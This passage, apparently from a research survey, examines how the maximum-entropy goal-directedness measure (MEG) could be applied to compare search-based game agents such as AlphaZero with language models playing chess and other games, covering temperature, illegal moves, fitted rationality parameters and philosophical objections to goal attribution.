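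But a small gap can have other causes. A system that moved at random would show no preferences, so g would be nearly flat and the gap close to zero. A vaguer belief can also shrink the gap, because the moves then differ less in expected value. The decoded beliefs did become vaguer after reasoning. The inferred values predicted only 45.2% of moves in new positions after reasoning and 29.2% before it, compared with 25% for random guessing. The same formula could be applied to a Sokoban network, whose states and moves are just as easy to record, but no one appears to have done so.

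## Scoring both systems on the same game

MEG requires only a system's behaviour, a candidate goal and access to the environment, so in principle a researcher could compute it for a search-based game agent and a prompted language model playing the same game. No one appears to have published such a comparison with MEG or any other formal measure. Xu and Rivera scored both tree search and a language model, but the two scores are different quantities. Other researchers have tested engines and language models on the same chess positions, or fitted a rationality parameter to language models' play in simple games.

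### What the two systems would have to share

Both systems would need to play the same game, with the same utility function, against the same opponent with a fixed policy, because players who face different opponents are solving different problems. An opponent that adapts to the player creates further difficulties because it changes what counts as a good policy. The actions should be the legal moves, and the researcher has to estimate how often each system picks each one.

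An exact score for a whole game requires soft value iteration over every position, which is feasible for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. In chess, a researcher could instead treat each position as a separate decision and use a strong engine's evaluation of each legal move as that move's utility. This also lets the researcher test both systems on the same positions, whereas in full games a stronger player would reach different ones.

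### A game with one move

The following example is illustrative. A player has four legal moves. Against the fixed opponent, one of them wins, two draw and one loses, so their utilities are 1, 0, 0 and −1. The forecasts that MEG considers give these moves probabilities proportional to e^β, 1, 1 and e^(−β). If a policy's average utility is u, the best-fitting value is

β = ln((1 + u)/(1 − u)),

and the score is

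MEG = βu − ln(e^β + 2 + e^(−β)) + ln 4.

Suppose a system plays the winning move with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Its average utility is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, so β = ln 4, and the score is 0.385. The table compares this system with two others:

| Probabilities (win, draw, draw, loss) | Average utility | Best forecast | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.386 |
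| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.64, 0.16, 0.16, 0.04 | 0.385 |
| 0.7, 0, 0, 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.49, 0.21, 0.21, 0.09 | 0.165 |

The last two systems find the winning move equally often, but one of them loses whenever it misses that move. A test that counted only best moves would give them the same result. According to the survey in *ChessQA* (2025), some chess tests for language models work this way, while others estimate playing strength from games against engines of known level.

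The system with the lowest score is less random than the one ranked just above it, since it plays only two of the four moves. MEG ranks it lower because its average utility is lower.

### Choosing a policy for the search agent

AlphaZero's search produces visit counts, and a program can turn them into a choice of move in several ways. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula,

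π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(b)^(1/τ),

where N(a) is the number of visits to move a and τ is a temperature. At τ = 1 the program samples moves in proportion to their visits, and as τ approaches 0 it always plays the most-visited move. *Search-contempt* (2025) points out that τ has no effect on the search itself. It changes only which move the program plays afterwards, and so which positions come up later in the game.

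Suppose that in the one-move game, 800 simulations give 560 visits to the winning move and 80 to each of the others. Sampling in proportion to these visits scores 0.385, while playing the top move scores 1.386. Now suppose that a language model answers with a single token, without reasoning first, and gives the winning move a probability of 0.85 and each of the others 0.05. Its temperature setting works in the same way as τ:

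| Temperature | Search agent | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| 0.5 | 1.060 | 1.304 |
| 1 | 0.385 | 0.736 |
| 2 | 0.086 | 0.199 |

With the language model at temperature 1, the search agent looks much more goal-directed if it plays as AlphaZero does in matches and much less so if it plays as AlphaZero does in training, even though the search and the language model are the same in both cases.

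Using the same temperature for both systems does not solve the problem, because the choice of temperature can change which system scores higher. Suppose a position has one winning move, two drawing moves and one losing move. At temperature 1, the first system gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.45, 0.10 and 0.05, and scores 0.125. The second gives them 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15, and scores 0.040. At temperatures close to 0, the first almost always plays a drawing move and scores close to 0, while the second almost always plays the winning move and scores close to 1.386.

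In the examples in *Transcendence* (2024), lowering the temperature of a chess-playing generative model raised its expected reward and made it settle on the correct move. Sandmann and colleagues ran two tournaments with the same networks, which played their top moves in the first and sampled at temperature 1 in the second. The full version of their main network was rated 2268 in the first and 1367 in the second. The reference engine that anchored the scale played its top move in both tournaments and won nearly every game against the sampling networks, so Sandmann and colleagues consider the absolute ratings in the second tournament meaningless. The 901-point difference therefore doesn't measure how much sampling weakened the network. A comparison of MEG scores could go wrong in the same way if a researcher let one system play its top move and made the other sample.

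#### What visit counts record

Visit counts are also an imperfect record of how good the search considers each move. Grill and colleagues (2020) show in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* that the distribution of visits approximately solves a different problem, which is to find the probabilities y that maximise

Σ q(a) y(a) − λ · KL(π_θ, y).

Here q(a) is the search's estimate of the value of move a, π_θ is the network's initial move probabilities, and KL measures how far y departs from them. The weight λ is c√N/(|A| + N), where N is the number of simulations, |A| is the number of moves and c is a constant that the programmers choose. With few simulations, the visits stay close to the network's probabilities. As N grows, they depend more on the estimated values.

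Suppose that the search in the one-move game starts with the exact values, the network's first guess is uniform, and c is 1. According to the formula, about 94% of visits go to the winning move after 100 simulations and about 98% after 800. A program that samples its move from these visits would have a MEG score of about 1.08 after 100 simulations and 1.25 after 800. Its goal and knowledge are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the length of the search.

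Silver and colleagues write that during training, AlphaZero adds random noise to the network's move probabilities for the current position so that the search tries more moves. Some visits therefore reflect deliberate exploration, and a researcher who sampled from training searches would count that exploration as a weaker pursuit of winning.

Grill and colleagues propose choosing moves from the exact solution instead of the visit counts, which worked better in their experiments, especially with few simulations. The two policies converge as the number of simulations grows, a result that *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) also uses. A single search can provide at least three policies to score: the most-visited move, the share of visits and the exact solution. For a measure of behaviour, the natural choice is the policy the program uses in the games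 under study, and the researcher should report it with the number of simulations.

### Sampling from a language model that reasons

When a language model answers without reasoning first, a researcher can read the probability of each move from the model's output. Arghal and colleagues note that this is a poor measure of the model's uncertainty after written reasoning, because the probability of the chosen action's token converges to 1 by the end of the reasoning. They instead counted how often the model chose each action over ten runs per grid, at a temperature of 0.7.

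The token probability is so high because the reasoning usually ends by naming the move. The model's uncertainty lies mostly in which reasoning it will write. The full probability of a move a is

P(a) = Σ P(r) · P(a | r),

where the sum runs over all the reasoning texts r that the model might write. If 70% of these texts recommend the winning move in the one-move game and 30% recommend the losing one, P(a | r) is close to 1 in every run, but the model's policy is 0.7, 0, 0, 0.3.

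A researcher who used token probabilities from a single run would calculate a MEG of 1.386 instead of the correct 0.165. The result would be the same whether the reasoning in that run recommended the winning move or the losing move, because the unsigned measure gives always losing the same score as always winning.

*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) illustrates that models can still vary their choices after reasoning. It tested them on matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. In one version, as the column player, Haiku chose "Left" in 19.4% of its replies, Gemma 4 in 16.2%, Qwen3.8 in 2.3% and Gemini in none. These figures combine three prize sizes, so some of the variation may come from the change in prize rather than from differences between replies to the same prompt.

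Temperature is also harder to interpret when a model reasons, because it affects every token of the reasoning and not just the move. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 play a bluffing game against itself at four temperatures. When the model's number was low enough to make bluffing attractive, it bluffed 57.0% of the time at temperature 0.3, 64.5% at 0.5, 49.5% at 0.7 and 55.4% at 1.0. These rates show no clear trend, but ten games per temperature may be too few to reveal one.

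Estimating a policy from reply frequencies also requires many replies. For the policy 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, the standard error of the MEG estimate is about 0.29 with ten replies, or three quarters of the true score of 0.385. With a hundred replies it is about 0.09. Fitting β to the same ten replies also raises the estimate by about 0.07 on average. An option that needs fewer replies per position is to collect one reply in each of several hundred positions and fit a single β to all of them. This gives an average score for the whole set but not a reliable score for any single position.

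### Illegal moves

AlphaZero removes illegal moves before it chooses, but a language model may answer with one. Suppose that in the one-move game a language model gives the winning move in 70% of its replies and an illegal move in the other 30%. Its score depends on what the researcher does with the illegal replies:

| Treatment of illegal replies | MEG |
|---|---|
| Discard them | 1.386 |
| Replace each with a random legal move | 0.541 |
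| Count them as a fifth action worth −1 | 0.314 |
| Record them as the losing legal move | 0.165 |

Discarding the illegal replies treats the model most like AlphaZero, but it hides a serious weakness and biases the sample, since a model is more likely to reply legally in positions it handles well. Counting illegal replies as a fifth action keeps the failures but raises the maximum score from ln 4 to ln 5. For a fair comparison, the researcher would have to add the same action for the search agent, which never takes it. A reasonable compromise is to score only the legal replies and report the rate of illegal ones next to the result.

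Pleiss and colleagues did something similar with a different measure of move quality. They ran one analysis that counts illegal moves as lost games and another that leaves them out. They also report that 14.4% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers and 0.47% of Gemini 3 Flash's were not valid chess notation. Claude gave illegal answers in about 30% of positions, so nearly half of its illegal answers were notation failures. A researcher who counted those failures as evidence against Claude having the goal of winning would partly be measuring how well it writes chess moves.

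The software can also record moves that the model never chose. Pechon-Elkins and Chun allowed 1,024 tokens per answer, and some reasoning models reached this limit before answering, so the parser recorded a default action without reporting an error. In the bluffing game, this happened in 99.5% of the entries for Kimi K2 and 86% of those for GPT-5-mini. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the parser recorded 78% of Kimi K2's moves as defections because the answers were empty. In the first version of the paper, they interpreted these defaults as a distinctive strategy and fitted a rationality parameter of 1.10 to them. They retracted both findings after checking the transcripts.

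### Longer games and larger vocabularies

MEG is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. A position with 35 legal moves can contribute at most ln 35, or about 3.6 nats, so 40 such positions can contribute at most about 142. If each token counted as an action, a language model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens could score up to 12.2 nats per token.

That would reward the model mainly for writing legal moves. Suppose every legal move is a single token and any other token loses the game. A model that chose evenly among 35 drawing moves would score ln(200,000/35), or about 8.7 nats, just for avoiding all the other tokens. Similarly, if all 4,672 of its network's outputs counted as actions, AlphaZero would score about 4.9 nats for choosing evenly among 35 legal moves, even though a filter its programmers wrote rules out the illegal ones. MacDermott and colleagues warn against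 the related mistake of measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it outputs, since that text consists of the model's own actions.

Scores from games of different lengths need a common scale, even when the actions are legal moves. The upper limit in the one-move game is ln 4, and dividing by it turns 1.386, 0.385 and 0.165 into 1, 0.28 and 0.12. But if two of the four moves won and the other two drew, a perfect player would score only ln 2, half the maximum.

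It therefore seems better to divide by the score of an optimal policy:

normalized MEG = MEG(π) / MEG(π*).

Every optimal policy π* has the same score, so the researcher can use any of them. A perfect player always gets 1 and a random player gets 0. For a set of positions, the researcher should calculate both scores over the whole set before dividing, since averaging the ratios would give an easy position as much weight as a difficult one.

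Normalization discards information about the amount of evidence and the difficulty of the task. A score of 0.28 could come from one decision or a thousand. In a position where 30 of 35 moves win and the rest draw, a player that always wins has a raw score of only 0.15 nats, compared with 3.6 if a single move wins, but both scores are 1 after normalization. The ratio is also undefined if all moves are equally good, and it requires knowledge of optimal play, which in chess means trusting an engine. Researchers should therefore also report the raw score and the number of decisions.

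### Engines and language models on the same positions

Pleiss and colleagues gave Leela and the language models the same positions, so their data come closest to what a shared MEG calculation would need. Besides the openings and scattered boards, the positions include 500 that were reached by ten random moves from each side and do not appear in a large database of master games.

They measured how much each move worsened the position according to Stockfish, in hundredths of a pawn and with a maximum of 1,000. The averages below include illegal moves, which count as 1,000:

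| Player | Openings | After random moves | Scattered boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest reasoning setting | 14.0 | 207.2 | 728.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, lowest reasoning setting | 34.8 | 434.1 | 829.7 |

With two seconds per position, Leela averaged between 3.9 and 53.7, depending on the type of position. GPT-5 at moderate reasoning effort averaged 11.7 in openings and 298.8 on scattered boards. The best language models were fairly close to Leela in openings but far behind on scattered boards, so comparing them only on openings would understate the gap.

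Pleiss and colleagues also divided each model's average loss on legal moves by the average loss of random legal play in the same type of position. In openings, GPT-5 at minimal effort had about a quarter of random play's average loss. On scattered boards, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 at minimal effort did no better than random play, even on legal moves alone. If a model did about as well as random play, its known-utility MEG would be close to 0, whatever its goal.

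The data and code are public, so another researcher could extend the analysis to MEG. Pleiss and colleagues needed Stockfish's evaluation only for the move each player chose. Computing MEG requires an evaluation of every legal move, which comes to around 50,000 evaluations if each position has about 35 legal moves. One answer per position would be enough to fit a single β for each player and type of position. The result would still depend on how the researcher converted Stockfish's evaluations into utilities.

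Full games provide a different kind of shared data. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) had each language model play 32 games against eight engines of different strengths, and placed the results on a scale anchored to the known ratings of Leela's networks. The paper's own model, Queen, designed to explain its moves, rated over 600 points above the general-purpose model Sol and over 450 above Gemini, both at high reasoning effort, but was still weaker than Leela. Each model played an average of four games per engine, so small differences in rating would be uncertain. The ratings put engines and language models on a common scale of playing strength, but they do not measure how a player divides its choices among the moves in a position.

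*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) compared language models with tree search on 121 games, using their judgements about the games rather than their moves. GPT-5's estimates of each game's expected result were close to those of Monte Carlo tree search, while the estimates of language models without reasoning were closer to one another than to those of tree search or people. Agreement about who is likely to win suggests that two systems understand a game in similar ways, but these judgements don't provide a policy that a measure of goal-directedness could score.

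### Rationality parameters fitted to language models

Economists have long used the same exponential formula as MEG to describe people who choose better options more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best. In their version, called quantal response equilibrium, the rationality parameter is usually written λ, and each player's expected utilities depend on how the others play. Pechon-Elkins and Chun applied the formula to 1,855 games played by seven language models, all at temperature 1.

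In their bluffing game, each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and decides which claims to challenge. After discarding the two models whose answers were mostly empty, they obtained these values:

| Model | λ in the bluffing game | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.11 | 0.93 to 1.31 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 0.73 to 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 0.70 to 0.86 |
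| DeepSeek V3 | 0.62 | 0.56 to 0.68 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.47 to 0.58 |

They do not treat these values as measures of rationality, partly because λ, unlike a MEG score, depends on the units of the payoffs and halves if all the payoffs double. λ also combines the model's preferences with the temperature at which the provider samples its answers. In addition, the utilities in the fit came from a set of payoffs that the first version of the paper described but the game never used. The models were told about different payoffs, so the values describe how closely they followed a goal they had not been given.

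In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the fitted λ was 0 for all six models with usable data, with upper limits of 0.002 or less. Yet the models were far from random, cooperating in 89% to 95% of their valid answers. A best fit at 0 means their choices were worth no more than random ones under the formula's utilities. The fit did not allow negative λ, but MEG does, so MEG could give the same cooperation a positive score, as evidence of either a different goal or a systematic failure to pursue this one.

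Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, fitted a related model to 22 language models in 13 games, with 30 runs of each game at temperature 1. They mainly report an average level of reasoning, where a player at each level responds to players at lower levels. This level and a second parameter, which adjusts for the game, determine how strongly the modelled player favours better options.

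The fitted levels vary greatly between games. GPT-o1 had a level of 4.74 in the basic competitive game and 0.14 in the basic game that mixes cooperation and competition. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.08 in the same competitive game and 4.23 in a cooperation game with high payoffs. A model's score in one game would therefore be a poor guide to its score in another. Six models had the same level, 4.225, in one game with incomplete information. This looks like a ceiling that the fit reaches when a model makes the same choice in every run.

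Pechon-Elkins and Chun also tested whether utilities were needed at all to predict the models' play. They compared the fitted formula with a simpler forecast, in which each model bluffs at its own fixed rate whatever the payoffs. On choices held out from the fit, the fixed rate predicted bluffing at least as well as every version of the formula. The rate could depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. GPT-4o-mini bluffed in 8% of the relevant rounds when the prompt presented the game as a story and in 65% to 67% when it listed the rules more formally, while Claude Haiku's rate stayed close to 59%. The prompts also differed in other ways; for example, only the story version used the word "bluff".

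## How the choice of goal and variables changes the answer

Pechon-Elkins and Chun at first scored language models against payoffs the models had never seen. That mistake is harder to make with a search-based game agent such as AlphaZero, whose training rewards only the result of the game, regardless of what an opponent says during a match. A language model gets its goal from the prompt, and a user may ask it to win one day and to let a child win the next.

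### Goals from training and goals from prompts

MacDermott and colleagues handle goals given in a prompt through the choice of target variables, the variables that the candidate utility function may depend on. The system must be able to influence at least one of them, or its score is 0. The others can be variables it only observes. They say the score fully captures the goal-directedness of a system that takes instructions only if the instruction is a target variable.

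A small calculation illustrates why. Suppose a game has two moves, one that wins and one that loses. In half of the rounds the prompt asks the player to win, and in the other half it asks the player to lose. A game agent ignores the prompt and always wins, while a language model always does what the prompt asks. Their MEG scores are:

| Candidate goal | Game agent | Language model |
|---|---|---|
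| Win | 0.69 | 0 |
| Follow the instruction | 0 | 0.69 |
| Best-fitting function of instruction and result | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If the researcher leaves the instruction out of the variables, the language model scores 0 for every utility function, even though it obeys perfectly. Including the instruction fixes this, but a model that always did the opposite of what the prompt asked would also score 0.69 in the last row. The researcher therefore has to report both the score and the utility function that fitted best.

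In most chess studies, the instruction never varies. Pleiss and colleagues, for example, always asked for the strongest move. Including a constant instruction among the target variables does not change the score, so a researcher could score game-playing agents and language models for winning in the same way. But the researcher would have to vary the instruction to find out whether the language model plays to win because of it or would play the same moves without it.

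A prompt may also compete with goals or habits from training. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the model sometimes fetched a key that was useless for its task. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that observers can safely assume animals have drives such as feeding and fleeing, whereas researchers still disagree about which drives language models have, if any. Observers are often also unsure what the model believes, so many combinations of goal and belief fit the same action.

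### Outcomes, moves and text

The target variables must also exclude the system's own actions. Otherwise, every deterministic policy would get the highest possible score, because it is the only optimal policy for a utility function that gives one point for the action the policy takes in each situation and zero for any other.

A chess program that always plays the first legal move in alphabetical order would score ln 35, or about 3.6 nats, in a position with 35 legal moves, which is the highest score any player could get there. Excluding the moves from the target variables and scoring only the result of the game would help avoid this. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalising complicated utility functions to avoid such results, but that would not help here because "play the alphabetically first move" is a very simple goal.

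MacDermott and colleagues warn against scoring a language model on its own text. At a temperature close to 0, a model gives practically the same reply to the same prompt every time, so some utility function over its text will fit almost perfectly, whether the model writes chess moves or gibberish. The researcher needs a variable that the text affects, which in chess can be the result of the game. In a conversation it may have to be the user's next reply, as when Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana".

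Many conversations have no such variable. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes that purely conversational models lack a clear distinction between acting and speaking. An observer can easily catch a model contradicting itself, but if the model never acts on either statement, the observer has little basis for deciding which one it believes.

Leaving out an important variable causes the opposite error. A program that tried to make games last as long as possible could look aimless to a researcher who recorded only wins and losses. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend treating a MEG score as evidence that depends on the variables chosen, and a low score as a lack of evidence for goal-directedness rather than evidence against it.

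They add that the score can depend on how finely a variable divides the outcomes. In the earlier one-move game, two systems both won 70% of the time but scored 0.385 and 0.165. The second scored lower because it lost whenever it did not win, while the first sometimes drew. If the researcher records only whether the system won, this difference disappears and both scores rise to 0.446.

### Several goals behind the same moves

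Even with the right variables, one set of moves can fit several goals. The following example is illustrative. A position has four moves: one checkmates immediately, one wins slowly, one draws and one loses. In position A, experts checkmate immediately. In position B, the fast win requires a risky sacrifice, and experts choose the slow win. A player makes the expert move both times. The table scores each position separately and, for the goal of winning quickly, values a slow win at half a fast one:

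| Candidate goal | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Win quickly | 1.39 | 0.14 |
| Play as experts do | 1.39 | 1.39 |

In position A, "win quickly" and "play as experts do" fit equally well, and both score higher than "win" because they each predict one move instead of two. Position B distinguishes between these two goals. A researcher with thousands of positions like A but none like B still could not tell which of the two the player had.

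"Play as experts do" is also a goal about the player's own moves, so MacDermott and colleagues' advice would exclude it. Imitation then has to be treated as a rival explanation, as it could be in Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. This matters more for a language model, which learned from human text, than for AlphaZero, which learned without human games.

A utility function that gives every outcome the same value fits any behaviour. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, observe that predictions based on such a goal are never false, but they are also uninformative. They exclude it by requiring that a non-trivial agent change its behaviour in some circumstances. MEG gives it a score of 0.

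### Predicting choices in new conditions

A goal that fits recorded behaviour may not predict what the system will do elsewhere. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves how much an observer can infer under favourable assumptions. It assumes that the AI maximises expected utility according to its own model of the world, that the observer can see that utility, and that the AI's beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer watches it.

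Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1, where the outcome also depends on blood pressure. The AI then has to treat new patients whose blood pressure another drug has fixed at a level z. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree on everything the observer has seen. In one, treatment 1 succeeds in 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 in 20%. In the other, treatment 1 succeeds in 40% and treatment 0 in 80%. So the observer cannot tell which treatment the AI will choose, even though they know its goal.

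Their first theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision. In this example, the smallest advantage that the AI might see in treatment 1 is

P₁(z, success) + P₀(z, failure) − 1,

where P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities observed under each treatment. The observer can rule out treatment 0 only if this number is positive, which requires that level z was already common in the data. Here it is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. The corresponding number for treatment 0 is −0.8, so the observer can rule out neither treatment.

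These results concern the AI's beliefs. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI whose real goal differs from the utility the observer sees. If the AI also counts at least 90% of the observed successes as successes, the two numbers fall to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer assumes no connection between the AI's goal and the observed utility, both fall to −1, the lowest possible value, and the observer can infer nothing from the AI's behaviour about its choices in the new environment.

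Researchers can still score behaviour in the conditions where it was recorded, but the score supports only limited conclusions about other conditions. Data from more environments can narrow the possibilities. There is less uncertainty with AlphaZero because researchers can read the rules that its search uses, whereas they have to infer what a language model believes about the board.

### The missing cheese

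Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their objections are variations on MacDermott and colleagues' mouse example. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so every strategy is equally good for getting cheese, and a mouse that wants some is indistinguishable from one that wanders at random. They conclude that, without further conditions, any agent is goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence under MacDermott and colleagues' definition.

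MEG already includes such a condition, because it gives a score of 0 for any utility the system cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this but reply that no behaviour could score above 0 in that grid, so the score does not prove that the mouse lacks the goal. They are right, and MacDermott and colleagues allow for this by treating a low score as a lack of evidence. The solution is to test the mouse in a grid with cheese. Similarly, a researcher learns nothing about either kind of chess player from a position where every move leads to the same result.

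In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the result depends on what counts as affecting the utility. But if both moves have the same expected utility, MEG is again 0. Rajcic and Søgaard describe objections of this kind as technical and easy to address.

### How finely to describe a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about granularity is harder to answer. They argue that, in general, it is very difficult to distinguish a goal from the same goal with one more condition attached. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any piece, it might want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later, and it might be just as satisfied with cream cheese. Similarly, a tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin.

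A researcher can score each version as a separate candidate. When two versions tie, an experiment can sometimes distinguish them, as position B does in the chess example. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives a similar answer to the worry that attributing a goal is only interpretation. It argues that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit and ties it to stated candidate goals.

Measuring systems against a candidate goal cannot identify the one true goal, since someone can always add another condition that no experiment has tested, but it is enough for comparing two systems on the same candidate. Board games make the comparison easier because the rules already divide the outcomes into wins, draws and losses. An instruction such as "help the user" doesn't define its outcomes this way, so two researchers could reasonably turn it into different utility functions.

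### Two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the grid. Each sees what the other decides, and both decide simultaneously. Their decisions therefore depend on each other, creating a loop that the causal diagrams behind MEG do not allow. Game theorists can handle such cases by looking for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player would gain by changing strategy alone, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that mutual influence makes goal-directedness computationally intractable to model.

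The loop comes partly from how the case is described, because two simultaneous choices cannot each cause the other. Jørgensen and colleagues avoid it by placing the mutual dependence between the players' strategies rather than between their individual decisions. Their example is two people who want to spend the evening together, one preferring the opera and the other football. The game has three equilibria: both go to the opera, both go to the football, or each chooses at random with certain probabilities. To find one player's best response, Jørgensen and colleagues hold the other player's strategy fixed.

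A researcher who wants to score only one player can fix the opponent's policy and treat the opponent as part of the environment. This removes the loop in which each player's policy depends on the other's. In chess, the players also take turns, so a move can depend only on earlier moves. The environment can even include an opponent that learns during the match, if its way of learning is fixed and the state includes the record of past games, though this makes the calculation much larger.

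The choice of opponent still affects the answer. Suppose a player can either draw safely or set a trap that wins against 80% of weak opponents and otherwise loses. The safe move is worth 0, while the trap is worth 0.6 on average against weak opponents and −1 against a perfect one. A player that expects perfect replies, as chess engines generally do, will choose the safe move. On the signed version of MEG, this player scores 0.69 against the perfect opponent and −0.69 against the weak ones, so a sound player can appear to be avoiding a win.

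### Interpretation and measurement

Rajcic and Søgaard's main argument starts from the reliance of behavioural measures on Dennett's intentional stance. Several attributions can predict behaviour equally well, and the stance gives no reason to call only one of them correct. They therefore think a score describes how well a system fits a modelling framework and should not be treated as a property of the system alone.

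They argue that looking inside the system does not solve the problem, because different internal mechanisms can serve the same goal. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against the methods researchers use on larger systems, which read activations while a network is running rather than weights. Using such methods on the Sokoban networks, researchers found plans that they could edit to change the player's route.

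A goal attribution can depend on an interpreter and still distinguish between systems. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) discusses interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if they explain its behaviour well. Beliefs and desires explain what people do but not what apples do, so an interpretationist can say that people have them and apples don't. MEG similarly depends on the researcher's choices, but two researchers who choose the same goal, variables and environment will calculate the same value for a given policy.

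Rajcic and Søgaard accept much of this. They do not consider the measures fundamentally misguided and are open to using them as heuristics, provided researchers state the assumptions and apply the measures only where appropriate. For safety work, they would prefer to observe systems in realistic simulations and look for features such as persistence, without first specifying a goal.

### Agency and reference frames

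Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the argument to agency in general. They start from an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal and adapts what it does to that goal. To decide whether a system meets these conditions, an observer must choose:

- where the system ends and its surroundings begin
- which causal variables to use in identifying the source of an action
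- what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal
- which changes in behaviour count as adapting

Together, these choices make up a reference frame. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C could have the goal of setting it to 20 °C, and dismissing that goal as meaningless requires a further principle. Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition and proof to future work.

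The boundary drawn around an agent matters for trained systems too. Kenton and colleagues counted the actor and the critic in actor-critic training as two agents. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a one-step version of this training, an observer can also treat the pair as a single agent that pursues the reward itself. Both descriptions are valid, but they involve different goals.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also suggest that researchers could select frames by their predictive power. An experiment by Jørgensen and colleagues shows how evidence can count against a frame. They simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on pollution levels, and tried to predict the results by treating each country as one agent. Their predictions had 88.6% less error than always predicting the original levels when the median vote decided, but 9.3%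 more when a randomly chosen citizen decided.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject frame-dependence because it makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. They also consider behaviour an unreliable guide, since the best poker player may lose through bad luck. They instead examine how a system processes information, and propose that a system can be an agent only if its own activity changes the rules by which it transforms its input.

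Their objection identifies a drawback of Abel and colleagues' view but does not show that the view is wrong. The alternative also seems to need a frame, because whether a language model's rules change during a game depends on whether the observer counts the growing text as part of the rules or as input. Relabelling mechanism variables in Kenton and colleagues' test raises the same problem.

### Holding the frame constant

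The arguments of Rajcic and Søgaard and of Abel and colleagues rule out a behavioural score that is independent of the goal, the variables and the observer's other choices, but a score can still be measured relative to those choices, just as speed is measured relative to a frame of reference. The problems of the missing cheese, the granularity of goals and the choice of boundary therefore require researchers to state their choices and keep them constant. The problem of the two mice is more serious when several players keep adapting to one another, because the score may then be impossible to calculate in practice. If nothing connects the observed utility to the system's real goal, Bellot and colleagues' result also rules out inferring what the system will choose in new conditions.

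To compare a game agent with a language model at chess, a researcher would have to give both the same game, goal and opponent. The researcher would also have to say whether the search counts as part of the game agent, and whether the parser and any tools count as part of the language model.

No one has a general rule for converting a goal-directedness score for one choice of goal or variables into a score for another. In the game with changing instructions, the game agent scores higher than the language model for winning, but the language model scores higher for following instructions, and neither goal's scores can be calculated from the other's. A researcher who reported only one of these goals would therefore determine which system ranked higher by choosing that goal.
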